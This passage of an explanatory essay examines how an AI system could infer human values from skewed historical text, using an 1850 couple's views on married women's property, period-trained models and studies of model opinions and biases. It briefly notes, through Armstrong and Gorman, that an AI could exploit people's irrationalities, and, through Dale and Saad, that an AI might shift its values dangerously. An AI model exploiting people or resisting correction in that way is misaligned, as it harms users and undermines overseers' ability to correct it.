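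The learner could instead look for the values people would have stated if nobody could punish or reward them for the answer. The husband's answer would probably stay the same, since he risked little by giving it. The wife depended on him for food and shelter, so her answer might change.

Or the learner could look for the values people would hold after learning the relevant facts, seeing how other arrangements work, and thinking the matter over. Either spouse might then change their mind.

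A historian describing 1850 needs the first standard, but someone asking whether the couple's agreement was a good reason to keep the law needs the second or third. Those two standards concern conversations that never took place, so no document contains the answer.

### What the husband wanted

Suppose that everything the husband wrote and did is on record, so the learner has no missing texts to worry about. It still could not work out what he wanted without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They treat behaviour as the joint product of two things that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function, R, which scores how much a person wants each possible action in each situation. The other is a planner, p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning,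 mistakes and false beliefs:

behaviour = p(R)

The husband may want control over his wife and be good at keeping it, or he may want her to be secure and wrongly believe that a woman with her own money will lose it to swindlers. Both explanations fit the letters, but they lead to different results under the third standard. Learning that wives manage money well would end his objection if he wanted her to be secure, but not if he wanted control.

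The theorem goes further. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. As far as his behaviour shows, then, the husband could want anything at all. Reversing both parts gives an especially awkward case. Let −p be the planner that does for any reward what p would do for its opposite. Then

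−p(−R) = p(R)

so a man who wants his wife to flourish, and mostly succeeds, behaves exactly like a man who wants to ruin her and is systematically wrong about how to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from an earlier result, that without assumptions about people's rationality a machine cannot rule out at least half of the worst possible loss, whatever it does.

Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function, and find that this measure doesn't pick out the right pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest, such as that the husband wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake. A sensible explanation is probably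 longer because it has to describe in detail how people go wrong. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

We can compare the severity of these problems using invented numbers. Suppose the learner halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit of program. If the reversal adds five bits, the sensible explanation is 32 times as probable as its opposite. But if the explanation in which the husband never errs is 100 bits shorter than the sensible one, it is about 10³⁰ times as probable. More observations cannot change these odds, since all the explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal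 arguments.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it cannot get these assumptions from observation alone. Russell's assumption that people generally make the obvious choice is one example. People share many such assumptions, which is why they often agree about one another's motives.

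For example, wealthy English fathers often put a daughter's inheritance into a trust, out of reach of her future husband. If the husband in the example did this, many readers would doubt that he believed wives' money was safest with their husbands, and would suspect that he wanted control at home. Suppose they think a controlling man would set up such a trust with probability 0.4, and a sincerely protective one with probability 0.1. Learning of the trust should then multiply their odds that he wanted control by four. But in choosing 0.1, they assume that a protective man is consistent. If he had never compared his wife's position with his daughter's, he might have been as likely as a controlling man to set up the trust, and it would not be evidence about his motives.

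Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, warns that a system trained on behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and optimise for them. A machine that took the husband's false belief for a preference would help him keep money from his wife. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman also conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, because it can use the irrationalities to exploit people. They therefore recommend teaching the AI values directly instead of having it learn people's biases first and then deduce their values from behaviour. This advice conflicts with correcting old texts by modelling their writers' errors. Someone would also still have to decide which of the husband's attitudes to label as values.

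### What the wife had adjusted to

*Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, begins with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. He thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Yet if satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping them from him would do him no harm. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because people have adjusted what they want to what they can have. Similarly, if the wife does not want property because the law has always denied it to her, her lack of interest is a poor defence of the law.

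According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks this adjustment is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. His definition covers only how a preference forms and leaves open what is good for the person. The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with deprivation. He argues in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that people in lasting hardship often come to terms with it, so a measure of their happiness or desires understates what they lack. He cites a 1944 survey of Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Few people would conclude that the widows were healthier. They may have learned to expect less or thought it improper to complain, and the survey results fit either explanation.

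*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, describes an Indian woman, Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. She eventually left, and now holds firm views about her bodily integrity and helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Her later opinion is some evidence of what she would have thought earlier with more knowledge and better options. Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and proposes a list of central human capabilities that governments should secure for everyone.

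Not everyone in a bad position has adapted to it, though. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a woman who cannot feed her daughter and realises that the child's survival depends on her marrying a man with a stable income. The paper argues that such forced trade-offs are not adaptive preferences. The woman may know exactly what she is giving up. The wife of 1850 could likewise want property and say that she didn't, to keep the peace with a man she could not afford to leave. Her statement therefore has at least four possible explanations, and the three standards treat them differently:

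| Why she opposes property for wives | As she lived | If she could speak freely | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is afraid of her husband | Against | In favour | Probably in favour |
| She is trading agreement for security | Against | In favour | Probably in favour |
| She has adjusted to the law | Against | Against | Perhaps in favour |
| She has thought about it and agrees | Against | Against | Perhaps against |

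Better options don't always change people's minds as they changed Vasanti's. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* concerns poor women who still prefer subordination to men after getting access to small loans. The essay finds that neither adaptation, as Nussbaum describes it, nor rational choice among limited options fully explains this preference, and uses theories of social recognition instead. A learner would be wrong about some women if it assumed that every wife would want her own property once she was free to have it.

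### Mill on what men could know

John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869) gives reasons to distrust what both spouses say. Mill argues that men know very little about women, because a man usually has the chance to study only one woman closely, his wife, and she has reason to show him only what pleases him. He adds that one can often infer what a man's wife is like from his opinions about women in general. A learner that reads fifty husbands' essays on the nature of women therefore has evidence about fifty wives at most, and poor evidence even about them. Mill writes that men's knowledge of women will remain superficial "until women themselves have told all that they have to tell".

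Mill does not think women have begun to write freely about themselves. They had only recently been able to publish, and few dared to write what men did not want to hear, because their literary success depended on men. He calls most of what women write about women "mere sycophancy to men". Adding novels by women could therefore correct a library's skew toward male authors without revealing much about what women would have said freely.

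Mill answers the objection that women accept their position by saying that many do not. Thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and nobody could know how many others silently wanted it. Complaining about a husband tended to provoke further ill-treatment, and subject groups usually begin by objecting to abuses of power rather than to the power itself. But he also thinks that men wanted willing obedience and had used the whole of women's education to produce it. A safe conversation might reveal wishes that women were hiding, but if education had formed the wishes themselves, women would answer sincerely and Mill would still distrust the answer.

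Mill denies that anyone knows women's nature, yet he is confident that women who flatter men are insincere and that few capable women would choose marriage on its existing terms if they had other respectable options. His answer is that the law does not need a theory of women's nature. Without restrictions, women can try things and decide for themselves, and nobody needs to forbid what they would never choose. A law that let wives own property would still let a wife give everything to her husband. Removing restrictions is often a good way to avoid choosing between the standards, but it works less well when one person's option changes another's position. A wife who valued a marriage without separate money might find her husband less willing to share his once she was legally expected to have her own.

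Before marrying Harriet Taylor in 1851, Mill signed a statement renouncing the powers that the law would give him over her property, although he had no legal means of giving them up. A man of the time could object to these powers, so the third standard need not mean judging 1850 by ideas that nobody then had.

### When people disagree with the correction

The philosopher Serene Khader accepts that some adaptive preferences are harmful, but warns against overriding the people who hold them. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that having such a preference does not show that a woman cannot think for herself. Outsiders who do not know her options may mistake a sensible compromise for a distorted value. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader still wants public institutions to intervene, through what she calls a deliberative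 perfectionist approach. It is perfectionist because it relies on an idea of what a flourishing life includes, and deliberative because the people concerned help work out what that means for them.

A machine could follow this approach with a living person by explaining why it doubted her answer and listening to her reply, but it cannot do so with the wife of 1850. It could at least keep her statement separate from its estimate of what she would have said, so that later readers could check or reject the correction.

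The English writer G. K. Chesterton objected more broadly to the living overruling the dead. In *Orthodoxy* (1908), he calls tradition "the democracy of the dead" because it gives our ancestors a vote. He argues that if it is wrong to ignore people because of the accident of their birth, it is also wrong to ignore them because of the accident of their death. This is a serious objection to the third standard, because a machine that always replaced what people believed with what they would believe on reflection might disregard every ancestral belief its designers disliked.

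But Chesterton's argument supports correcting the written record for who wrote it, and arguably for who could speak freely. He trusts legends more than books, because a legend usually comes from the majority of a village, who are sane, and a book from the one man in it who is mad. His democracy would also need the votes of wives and servants who left no writing. His argument does not settle how much a vote should count if the voter had never seen an alternative. Mill thinks a widespread custom is good evidence when people adopted it after comparing it with other arrangements, and argues that nobody made such a comparison before subjecting women to men.

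A related objection is that whoever corrects the record will import their own politics. Armstrong and Mindermann lend this some support by citing a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They conclude that any division of behaviour into goals and mistakes would reflect the culture and personality of whoever made it. A modern designer might attribute every opinion he disliked to fear or ignorance and treat every opinion he shared as sincere. One safeguard is to apply the same tests to both kinds of opinion. If a wife who opposed property rights for wives may have been trying to please her husband, a wife who demanded them may have been trying to please radical friends. But the learner should not assume that the two pressures were equally strong, since the husband controlled her income and her friends did not. Leaving the record uncorrected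 is not neutral either, because it preserves the effects of that control.

*Position* (2026), subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", tries to avoid basing the essentials on anyone's preferences. It argues that developers should give AI systems the fixed goal of competence, limited by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt them to people's differing values only within those limits. Accuracy would help correct the husband's belief about swindlers. But lawfulness would have put a machine in 1850 on his side, since the law gave him his wife's money. Designers also have to decide which goal and limits to fix.

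### Whether a bad origin discredits a value

Much of the case against the couple's opinion concerns where it came from. Mill says he would accept the verdict of custom unless he could show "that my judge has been tampered with", and then argues that force established men's authority and education preserved it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments of this type that start from natural selection. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You have lost your reason for the belief, but it could still be true by coincidence.

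Similarly, if husbands' interests explain why people thought that wives should not own property, the popularity of that opinion is no longer evidence for it. A learner would still need an independent reason to think that wives should own property, such as the harm that women suffered without it. The values of whoever corrects the bias have causes too. Someone who rejected every opinion that self-interest or upbringing helped to produce would have few opinions left, and Dale and Saad note that the broadest debunking arguments are also arguably the least plausible.

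They point out that such arguments could affect whose preferences a system counts at all. If prejudice in favour of their own group had thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, designers might decide to exclude those people. Designers could also use such an argument to show that an existing exclusion rests on prejudice. In the 1850 example, the first use could remove the husband's vote and the second could restore the wife's. The second seems much safer, because wrongly including someone still leaves the machine with everyone else's preferences, while wrongly excluding someone may remove the evidence of the mistake.

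Dale and Saad would rather an AI change its values too little in response to these arguments than too much, because a wrong response could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe. If the AI changes too little, people can correct that later, provided the system lets them. Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when a majority, or even all, of its members agreed. This caution makes sense for a very powerful machine, but delay harms people such as the wife in the example, who would have had to wait for Parliament to change the law in 1870 and 1882. A machine could reduce this harm by keeping its own values stable while telling people about the arguments against theirs.

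### Values that better-informed people would hold

The third standard belongs to a family of philosophical theories that define what is good for people by what they would want under better conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend these ideal-preference theories for very powerful AI. They start from people's desires about their own desires, such as Mary's wish that she did not want to eat cake. A machine could therefore aim at the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI following it would act on the wishes people would converge on if they knew more, thought faster and had characters closer to the ones they would like to have.

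This is a reply to the charge of imported politics, because the correction is meant to come from the people themselves. It also allows for moral progress, instead of locking in the values people had when the machine was built. It may remove some contradictions and disagreements too. If two people's religious wishes rest on factual errors, for instance, learning the truth might bring those wishes closer together.

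The wife's case shows how hard it is to leave out the corrector's judgement. If a machine asked her which desires she wished she had, she might say that she wanted to be more obedient, because she had learned that good wives were. Her wishes about her own desires could be as adaptive as the desires themselves. The machine could imagine her with a different upbringing, but then it would have to choose the upbringing. Muehlhauser and Helm single out Yudkowsky's further condition that people "had grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes the whole procedure as loosely defined and notes that nobody knows whether it would converge or have a unique result. Even if it did, predicting how real people would change their minds would still be a problem.

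Muehlhauser and Helm also leave open whose values a machine should extrapolate. The answer matters more when reflection changes fewer minds. If a share s of the starting group supports property for wives, a share c of the opponents would come round on reflection, and no supporters would change their minds, then

support after reflection = s + c × (1 − s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the people who left texts and 45% of all adults support some moral position, and that reflection would convert 40% of opponents in either group. Support would rise to 46% among those who left texts and 67% among all adults, so the choice of starting group decides which side has the majority. If reflection would convert 90% of opponents, support would rise to 91% and about 95%, and the choice would hardly matter. A designer who doesn't know how far people's values would converge therefore has a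 strong reason to start from everyone, including those who left no texts.

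## Whether trained models take over the values of their text

If skewed text produces skewed values, a language model should express whatever attitudes are common in its training text, regardless of the values its designers want it to learn. The most direct test uses period models, which researchers train from scratch on text written before a chosen date, so later writing should not influence their answers. The models that Madhusudan and colleagues tuned on each decade's bestsellers provide a less direct test because they had already learned from large modern collections of text.

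### How researchers build period models

One of the largest period models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a model of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computation. Comparing the two models' moral judgements would show fairly cleanly how the training text affects those judgements, but Levine and colleagues compared only the models' knowledge, numeracy, programming and grasp of language.

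In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of that text comes from books in Harvard's library. Records of London's Old Bailey court, a rare source on people who could not write, make up 0.07%. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained much smaller models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals.

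Keeping later text out of the training data is surprisingly hard. The 1913 model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both facts to serials that the library had dated by their first volume, including a congressional journal that started in 1789. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a worse failure with Classical Chinese. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection contained almost nothing written after 1644 except twentieth-century material.

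Researchers can test a period model for leaked facts by asking it about later events. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked as well, which is harder to detect. But leaked modern values would make the model's answers more modern, so leakage cannot explain answers that sound old-fashioned.

A more serious complication is that a newly trained model only continues text, so researchers have to teach it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues began with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's responses, and trained talkie to produce the kind it judged better. They acknowledge that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version answered in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an example response only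 if its words came from a pre-1913 source passage or a short list of function words. A language model still ranked the candidates for their smaller set of examples, so modern taste may have affected which passages they used.

### Twelve moral questions

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie's moral judgements with those of OpenAI's gpt-5.5. It used twelve questions, eight adapted from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, whose relevant questions date from 1972 onwards. The questions covered married women's paid work, women in high political office, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations, the employment of an openly gay teacher, interracial marriage, capital punishment, euthanasia, spanking, and police permits for guns.

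The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary. One was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Each model completed the sentence with a one-word judgement and then a short reason. The researchers sampled each model at least 25 times per sentence and kept one answer, normally from the side with the most answers. The two models' answers were on opposite sides for ten of the twelve questions. In Talkie's answers, spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable, and interracial marriage was unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

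This is good evidence that a model trained on old text can express old attitudes. It doesn't show how often the two models would disagree about morality in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, and picked the later survey's questions partly because opinion on them had changed a great deal. Talkie also gave answers both for and against spanking and euthanasia, which a single chosen answer hides. In one appendix, Yakura and colleagues say the version of talkie that gave the answers was instruction-tuned, but in another they say it wasn't, so it is unclear whether a modern judge influenced the answers.

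The researchers also compared talkie with the oldest available polls, a rare test of a period model against people instead of texts. Its answers matched the direction of public opinion on five of the eight Gallup questions. Random guessing would match at least five 36% of the time. Without the abortion question, where the poll asked about particular cases, the result is five of seven, which guessing would equal or beat 23% of the time. The mismatches could mean that published writers differed from the public, or that opinion changed between the texts and the polls.

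The main experiment tested how talkie affects people today. Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 adults in Britain and the United States and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to gpt-5.5. Each participant talked with the model and tried to predict how it would complete four of the twelve sentences. Before and after, participants rated how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Both groups initially rated people a century ago higher. After using talkie, participants lowered that rating from 5.49 to 4.66, slightly below their rating of people today. The gpt-5.5 group lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39.

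The participants treated talkie's answers as evidence about people in 1930. Yakura and colleagues caution that talkie extrapolates from what people wrote and preserved, which does not establish what people in 1930 believed. Many participants asked about women's rights, race and homosexuality, but then changed their minds about kindness and honesty, which are separate matters. Their new view of the past may be more accurate, since surveys give little support to the idea that morality has declined. But a value learner that used talkie to draw such conclusions about the people of 1930 would first need a selection model to account for which views were written down and preserved.

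### Prompts that name a group

Kocur's Polish models had no post-training, so what they wrote depended only on their training text and the prompt, as their spelling shows. Before 1918, Polish printers spelled the word for "commission" either *komisya* or *komisja*, and only the second form later became standard. Given neutral prompts, the largest model used the newer type of spelling 27% of the time, against 33% in comparable text it had not seen, a difference well within chance. When Kocur put four passages in the older spelling before the prompt, the rate fell to 3%. The model's default therefore came from the mix of spellings in its training text, and a short context could override it.

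Prejudice seems to depend on context too. Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group, and 320 of the continuations (12.4%) mentioned one. He read 32 of these in random order and judged three prejudiced. If those 32 were typical, about 1.2% of the continuations were prejudiced (0.124 × 3/32). With so few cases, the true figure could easily be from 0.4% to 3%.

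The results were very different when the prompt was "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period. The 107-million-parameter model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model wrote what looked like a demographic report, which put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province that it said had once had 82,000 Jews in all. These are single samples, so they don't show how often the models produce such text. The prompt's wording also matters, because people who wrote about a "Jewish question" had already framed Jews as a problem. A fairer comparison would use neutral sentences that happen to mention a Jewish person.

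Still, a developer who tested such a model only with prompts that named no group would see very little prejudice, whereas a system deciding a Jewish applicant's case would have a group named in its prompt. Having another model judge the output may not help much. When Kocur had five modern language models judge 301 of the continuations by the same written criterion, the share they called prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, depending on the model.

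### What post-training changes

Most people use models that developers have trained further on examples of good answers and on judgements of which answers are better. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models with and without this kind of training. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and compared the probabilities of the models' answers with the opinions of Americans as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. For each question they computed

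agreement = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

where distance is how far, on average, the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public divides 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% across four options. A model that divides 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% scores 0.87. A model that always picks the third option, which is as popular as any, scores only 0.70 because it leaves out most of the disagreement.

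The models trained without human feedback expressed opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. The models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, educated, wealthier and non-religious people. One of them, text-davinci-003, gave more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden. Santurkar and colleagues note that the shift is consistent with the demographics of the people OpenAI had hired to judge answers, who were mostly young and had college degrees. These models are now old and the surveys were American, but the result shows that feedback from a much smaller group of people can change the opinions a model expresses after training on a vast collection of text.

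The mathematics of training on judgements helps explain how. A common method rewards answers that people prefer but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. In theory, the best balance satisfies

odds after = odds before × e^(difference in reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. In the invented passages about wives, "choose" had a probability of 25%, so the odds on it were 1 to 3. If raters like "choose" enough for the exponential to equal 27, the odds become 9 to 1 and the minority attitude now appears 90% of the time. But an opinion that began with a probability of one in a million would still appear only about 27 times in a million. An opinion that began at zero would stay there, as a hypothesis with a prior of zero does.

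The opinions a model can express therefore depend mainly on its training text, but the ones it favours also depend on post-training and can contradict the text. Developers can add a missing opinion by writing examples of it, but only if they already know what it is. They could easily make a model stop advising wives to obey their husbands, but it would be much harder to make it express the wishes of a footman whom nobody had described.

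### How models weigh lives

Researchers led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, looked for a model's preferences by making it choose repeatedly between two outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they fitted each outcome with a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. To compare groups of people, they varied the number of lives N and fitted a curve, which has the form

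utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

The researchers then calculated how many lives from one group had the same utility as a given number from another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a life in the United States had much lower utility than a life in China, which had lower utility than a life in Pakistan.

If American authors favour Americans, a model that simply took over the values of English text should have favoured them too. Post-training may have caused the reversal, but the ranking alone does not show this. English text also includes much about global poverty, so a model forced to choose might treat nationality as a clue to who most needs help.

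These exchange rates can also sound more dramatic than the choices behind them. In an invented example, groups A and B have the same a, and b is 0.5 higher for A. If the noise in each utility has a standard deviation of one, the model chooses A over an equal number from B 64% of the time. The number of lives in B worth one life in A is

e^(0.5 / a)

which is 2.7 if a is 0.5, but 148 if a is 0.1. The smaller a is, the less the model responds to the number of lives at stake. So a very high exchange rate may come from a mild preference between groups combined with a poor sense of quantity.

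More recent work casts doubt on whether such preferences are a fixed property of a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries shift with the deployment context. Requiring a model to choose can also create an opinion. Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models answered political questions substantially differently when they could respond freely, and that paraphrasing a question could change the answer. In Yakura and colleagues' study, gpt-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early samples, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Some of gpt-5.5's ten disagreements with talkie may therefore be firmer than others.

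*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to models' choices again. Among countries, DeepSeek ranked saving people from Kenya, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo highest, broadly as GPT-4o had. But it ranked Christians first among religious groups, so it did not simply favour whoever had written less of the English text. The paper also tested whether models did better work when an outcome they ranked highly was at stake. Blind comparisons of 8,400 pairs of outputs showed no overall advantage, although the outcomes at stake in each pair usually had very different fitted utilities. A model's choices on a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a task.

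### Decisions about job applicants

Hiring is a more practical test, because employers might really give a model this decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several commercial and open models decide whether to interview applicants whose details signalled different races and sexes. Instructions to avoid discrimination worked well in simple tests. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

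Word vectors computed from ordinary text place men's names closer to career words than women's names, so a model that only reproduced such associations would more likely have favoured men. Human employers have often favoured white applicants. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often than similar applicants with Black-sounding names. Post-training that discourages discrimination is a likely reason the models leaned the other way. But their training text also includes articles about unfair hiring and the websites of companies that want more diverse staff, and the added company descriptions may have led the models to draw more on such writing.

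The models' written explanations did not reveal the preference, and anti-discrimination instructions no longer removed it. Karvonen and Marks then found patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models ran. This reduced the differences to less than 2.5%, and usually to less than 1%.

That remedy suits hiring, where equally qualified applicants should have equal chances whatever their race or sex. It would work poorly for a value learner meant to correct a skewed record. To interpret a maid's praise of her employers, the learner needs to use the fact that a maid wrote it. Developers would have to let it use information about groups to interpret evidence but not to favour one applicant over another.

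### Over-correction

A correction can be too large, or apply where nothing needed correcting. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after it depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Varied images may give users a more accurate idea of who can be a doctor, but they give a false idea of who served in the German army of 1943, and perhaps of what that army stood for.

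Opinions are easier to over-correct than pictures because the mistake is harder to see. In the invented passages about wives, 75% recommend obedience, but 55% would have if women had written half of them. Suppose post-training makes a model recommend obedience in 5% of its answers. If a wife asks for advice today, 5% may still be too high. But if a historian asks the same model what men and women of the period thought, and it answers from the same 5% default, its estimate is 50 points too low, while the uncorrected text was only 20 points too high.

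A developer who compared the model only with the original text would probably count the change as progress, because the old prejudice had almost disappeared. To recognise the new error, the developer would need an independent estimate of what women of the period thought. A survey can provide such an estimate for living people. Santurkar and colleagues could tell that text-davinci-003 had moved too far because far fewer than 99% of the Americans Pew surveyed approved of their president.

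## Whether a model can recover what its text leaves out

Researchers can also use surveys to check whether a model can work out the views of living people who wrote little of its training text. They can use the historical record to check whether it can work out moral views that became common only after that text was written.

### Answering as a member of a group

In persona prompting, a researcher asks a model to answer as a member of a named group. Argyle and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for it. They turned the survey answers of real American voters into short first-person biographies and had GPT-3 complete each one with a vote. GPT-3 chose the same candidate as the voter in at least 85% of cases. But the biographies included the voter's party, which usually predicts an American's vote.

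Later studies went beyond elections. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the responses of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters' predictions. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's choices between pairs of life stories with those of a broadly representative sample of Americans. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

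A model could agree with people more often than they agree with each other by knowing only what the majority prefers. If 70% of people choose the first of two lives, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always chooses the first life agrees with a random person 70% of the time, although it is wrong about everyone in the minority. Similarly, a model can predict the average effect of an experiment on Americans without understanding any small group of them.

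Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, had four models, including GPT-4, answer questions as people of 16 identities, such as women, Black men and people with impaired vision. They also recruited 3,200 people and collected, for each identity, answers from members and imitations by outsiders. They then measured which of the two the models' answers resembled more.

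The researchers expected the models to resemble the outsiders because training text rarely states who wrote it. When a passage mentions "a blind person", the author may well be someone else. A prompt containing those words therefore leads a model towards text about blind people, which blind people may not have written.

Four models were asked what belonging to a group is like, and their answers were compared on six measures, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The last figure is surprising, since White authors wrote a great deal of the training text. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so outsiders write much of the text that does mention it. If so, a model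 asked to answer as a member of a named group can imitate that group poorly even when its members wrote much of the training text.

On two questions where a person's identity might affect the answer, including one about immigration, the models' answers for White people were closer to the imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons, versus 27 for people with impaired vision. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive.

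Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the model's answers closer to those of real members of the group, though the two still differed. Names help because they often appear beside text their owners wrote. But a name does not indicate whether someone is blind, and a novel by someone who employed servants may leave a footman unnamed.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than those of real group members. They attribute this to the training penalty, which they say favors the more likely answer. That explanation seems incomplete, because in the invented passages about wives, a model gets its lowest penalty by giving "obey" a probability of 75%, its actual share, not by writing it every time. Post-training and low temperature settings probably contribute too. Raising the temperature reduced the problem but didn't remove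 it. A higher temperature makes all rare answers more common, including those that nobody in the group would give.

The four models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But any model trained on text that doesn't identify its authors has the same difficulty with labels. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on data that link answers to the people who gave them.

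### Training on surveys

Surveys contain this link. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,229 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question and group, the model had to predict what share of the group chose each option. The penalty was

penalty = sum over options of people's share × log₂ (people's share / model's probability)

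If a group splits 60% to 40% and the model predicts 90% to 10%, the penalty is 0.45 bits. The penalty is zero only when the model predicts 60% to 40%, so this training directly discourages flattening.

They then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other surveys, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They measured error by the same kind of distance between answers that Santurkar and colleagues used. These are the average errors for 22 groups, with the largest model, Llama 3 70B:

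| Prediction | Pew | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 after training on surveys | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same group | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row shows the error that remains because a survey reaches only some members of a group. On the Pew questions, the best prompt closed about 27% of the gap between Llama 3's error and that limit, measured from the error of giving every answer equal probability. Training on surveys closed 57% of the gap, but the error after training was still three times the limit.

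The improvement was substantial and extended to topics the training questions had not covered. The model may have already learned a good deal about these groups from text, and training on the surveys taught it to use that knowledge. Or the surveys may have supplied knowledge the text lacked. The results fit both explanations, and in either case the improvement depended on surveying tens of thousands of living people.

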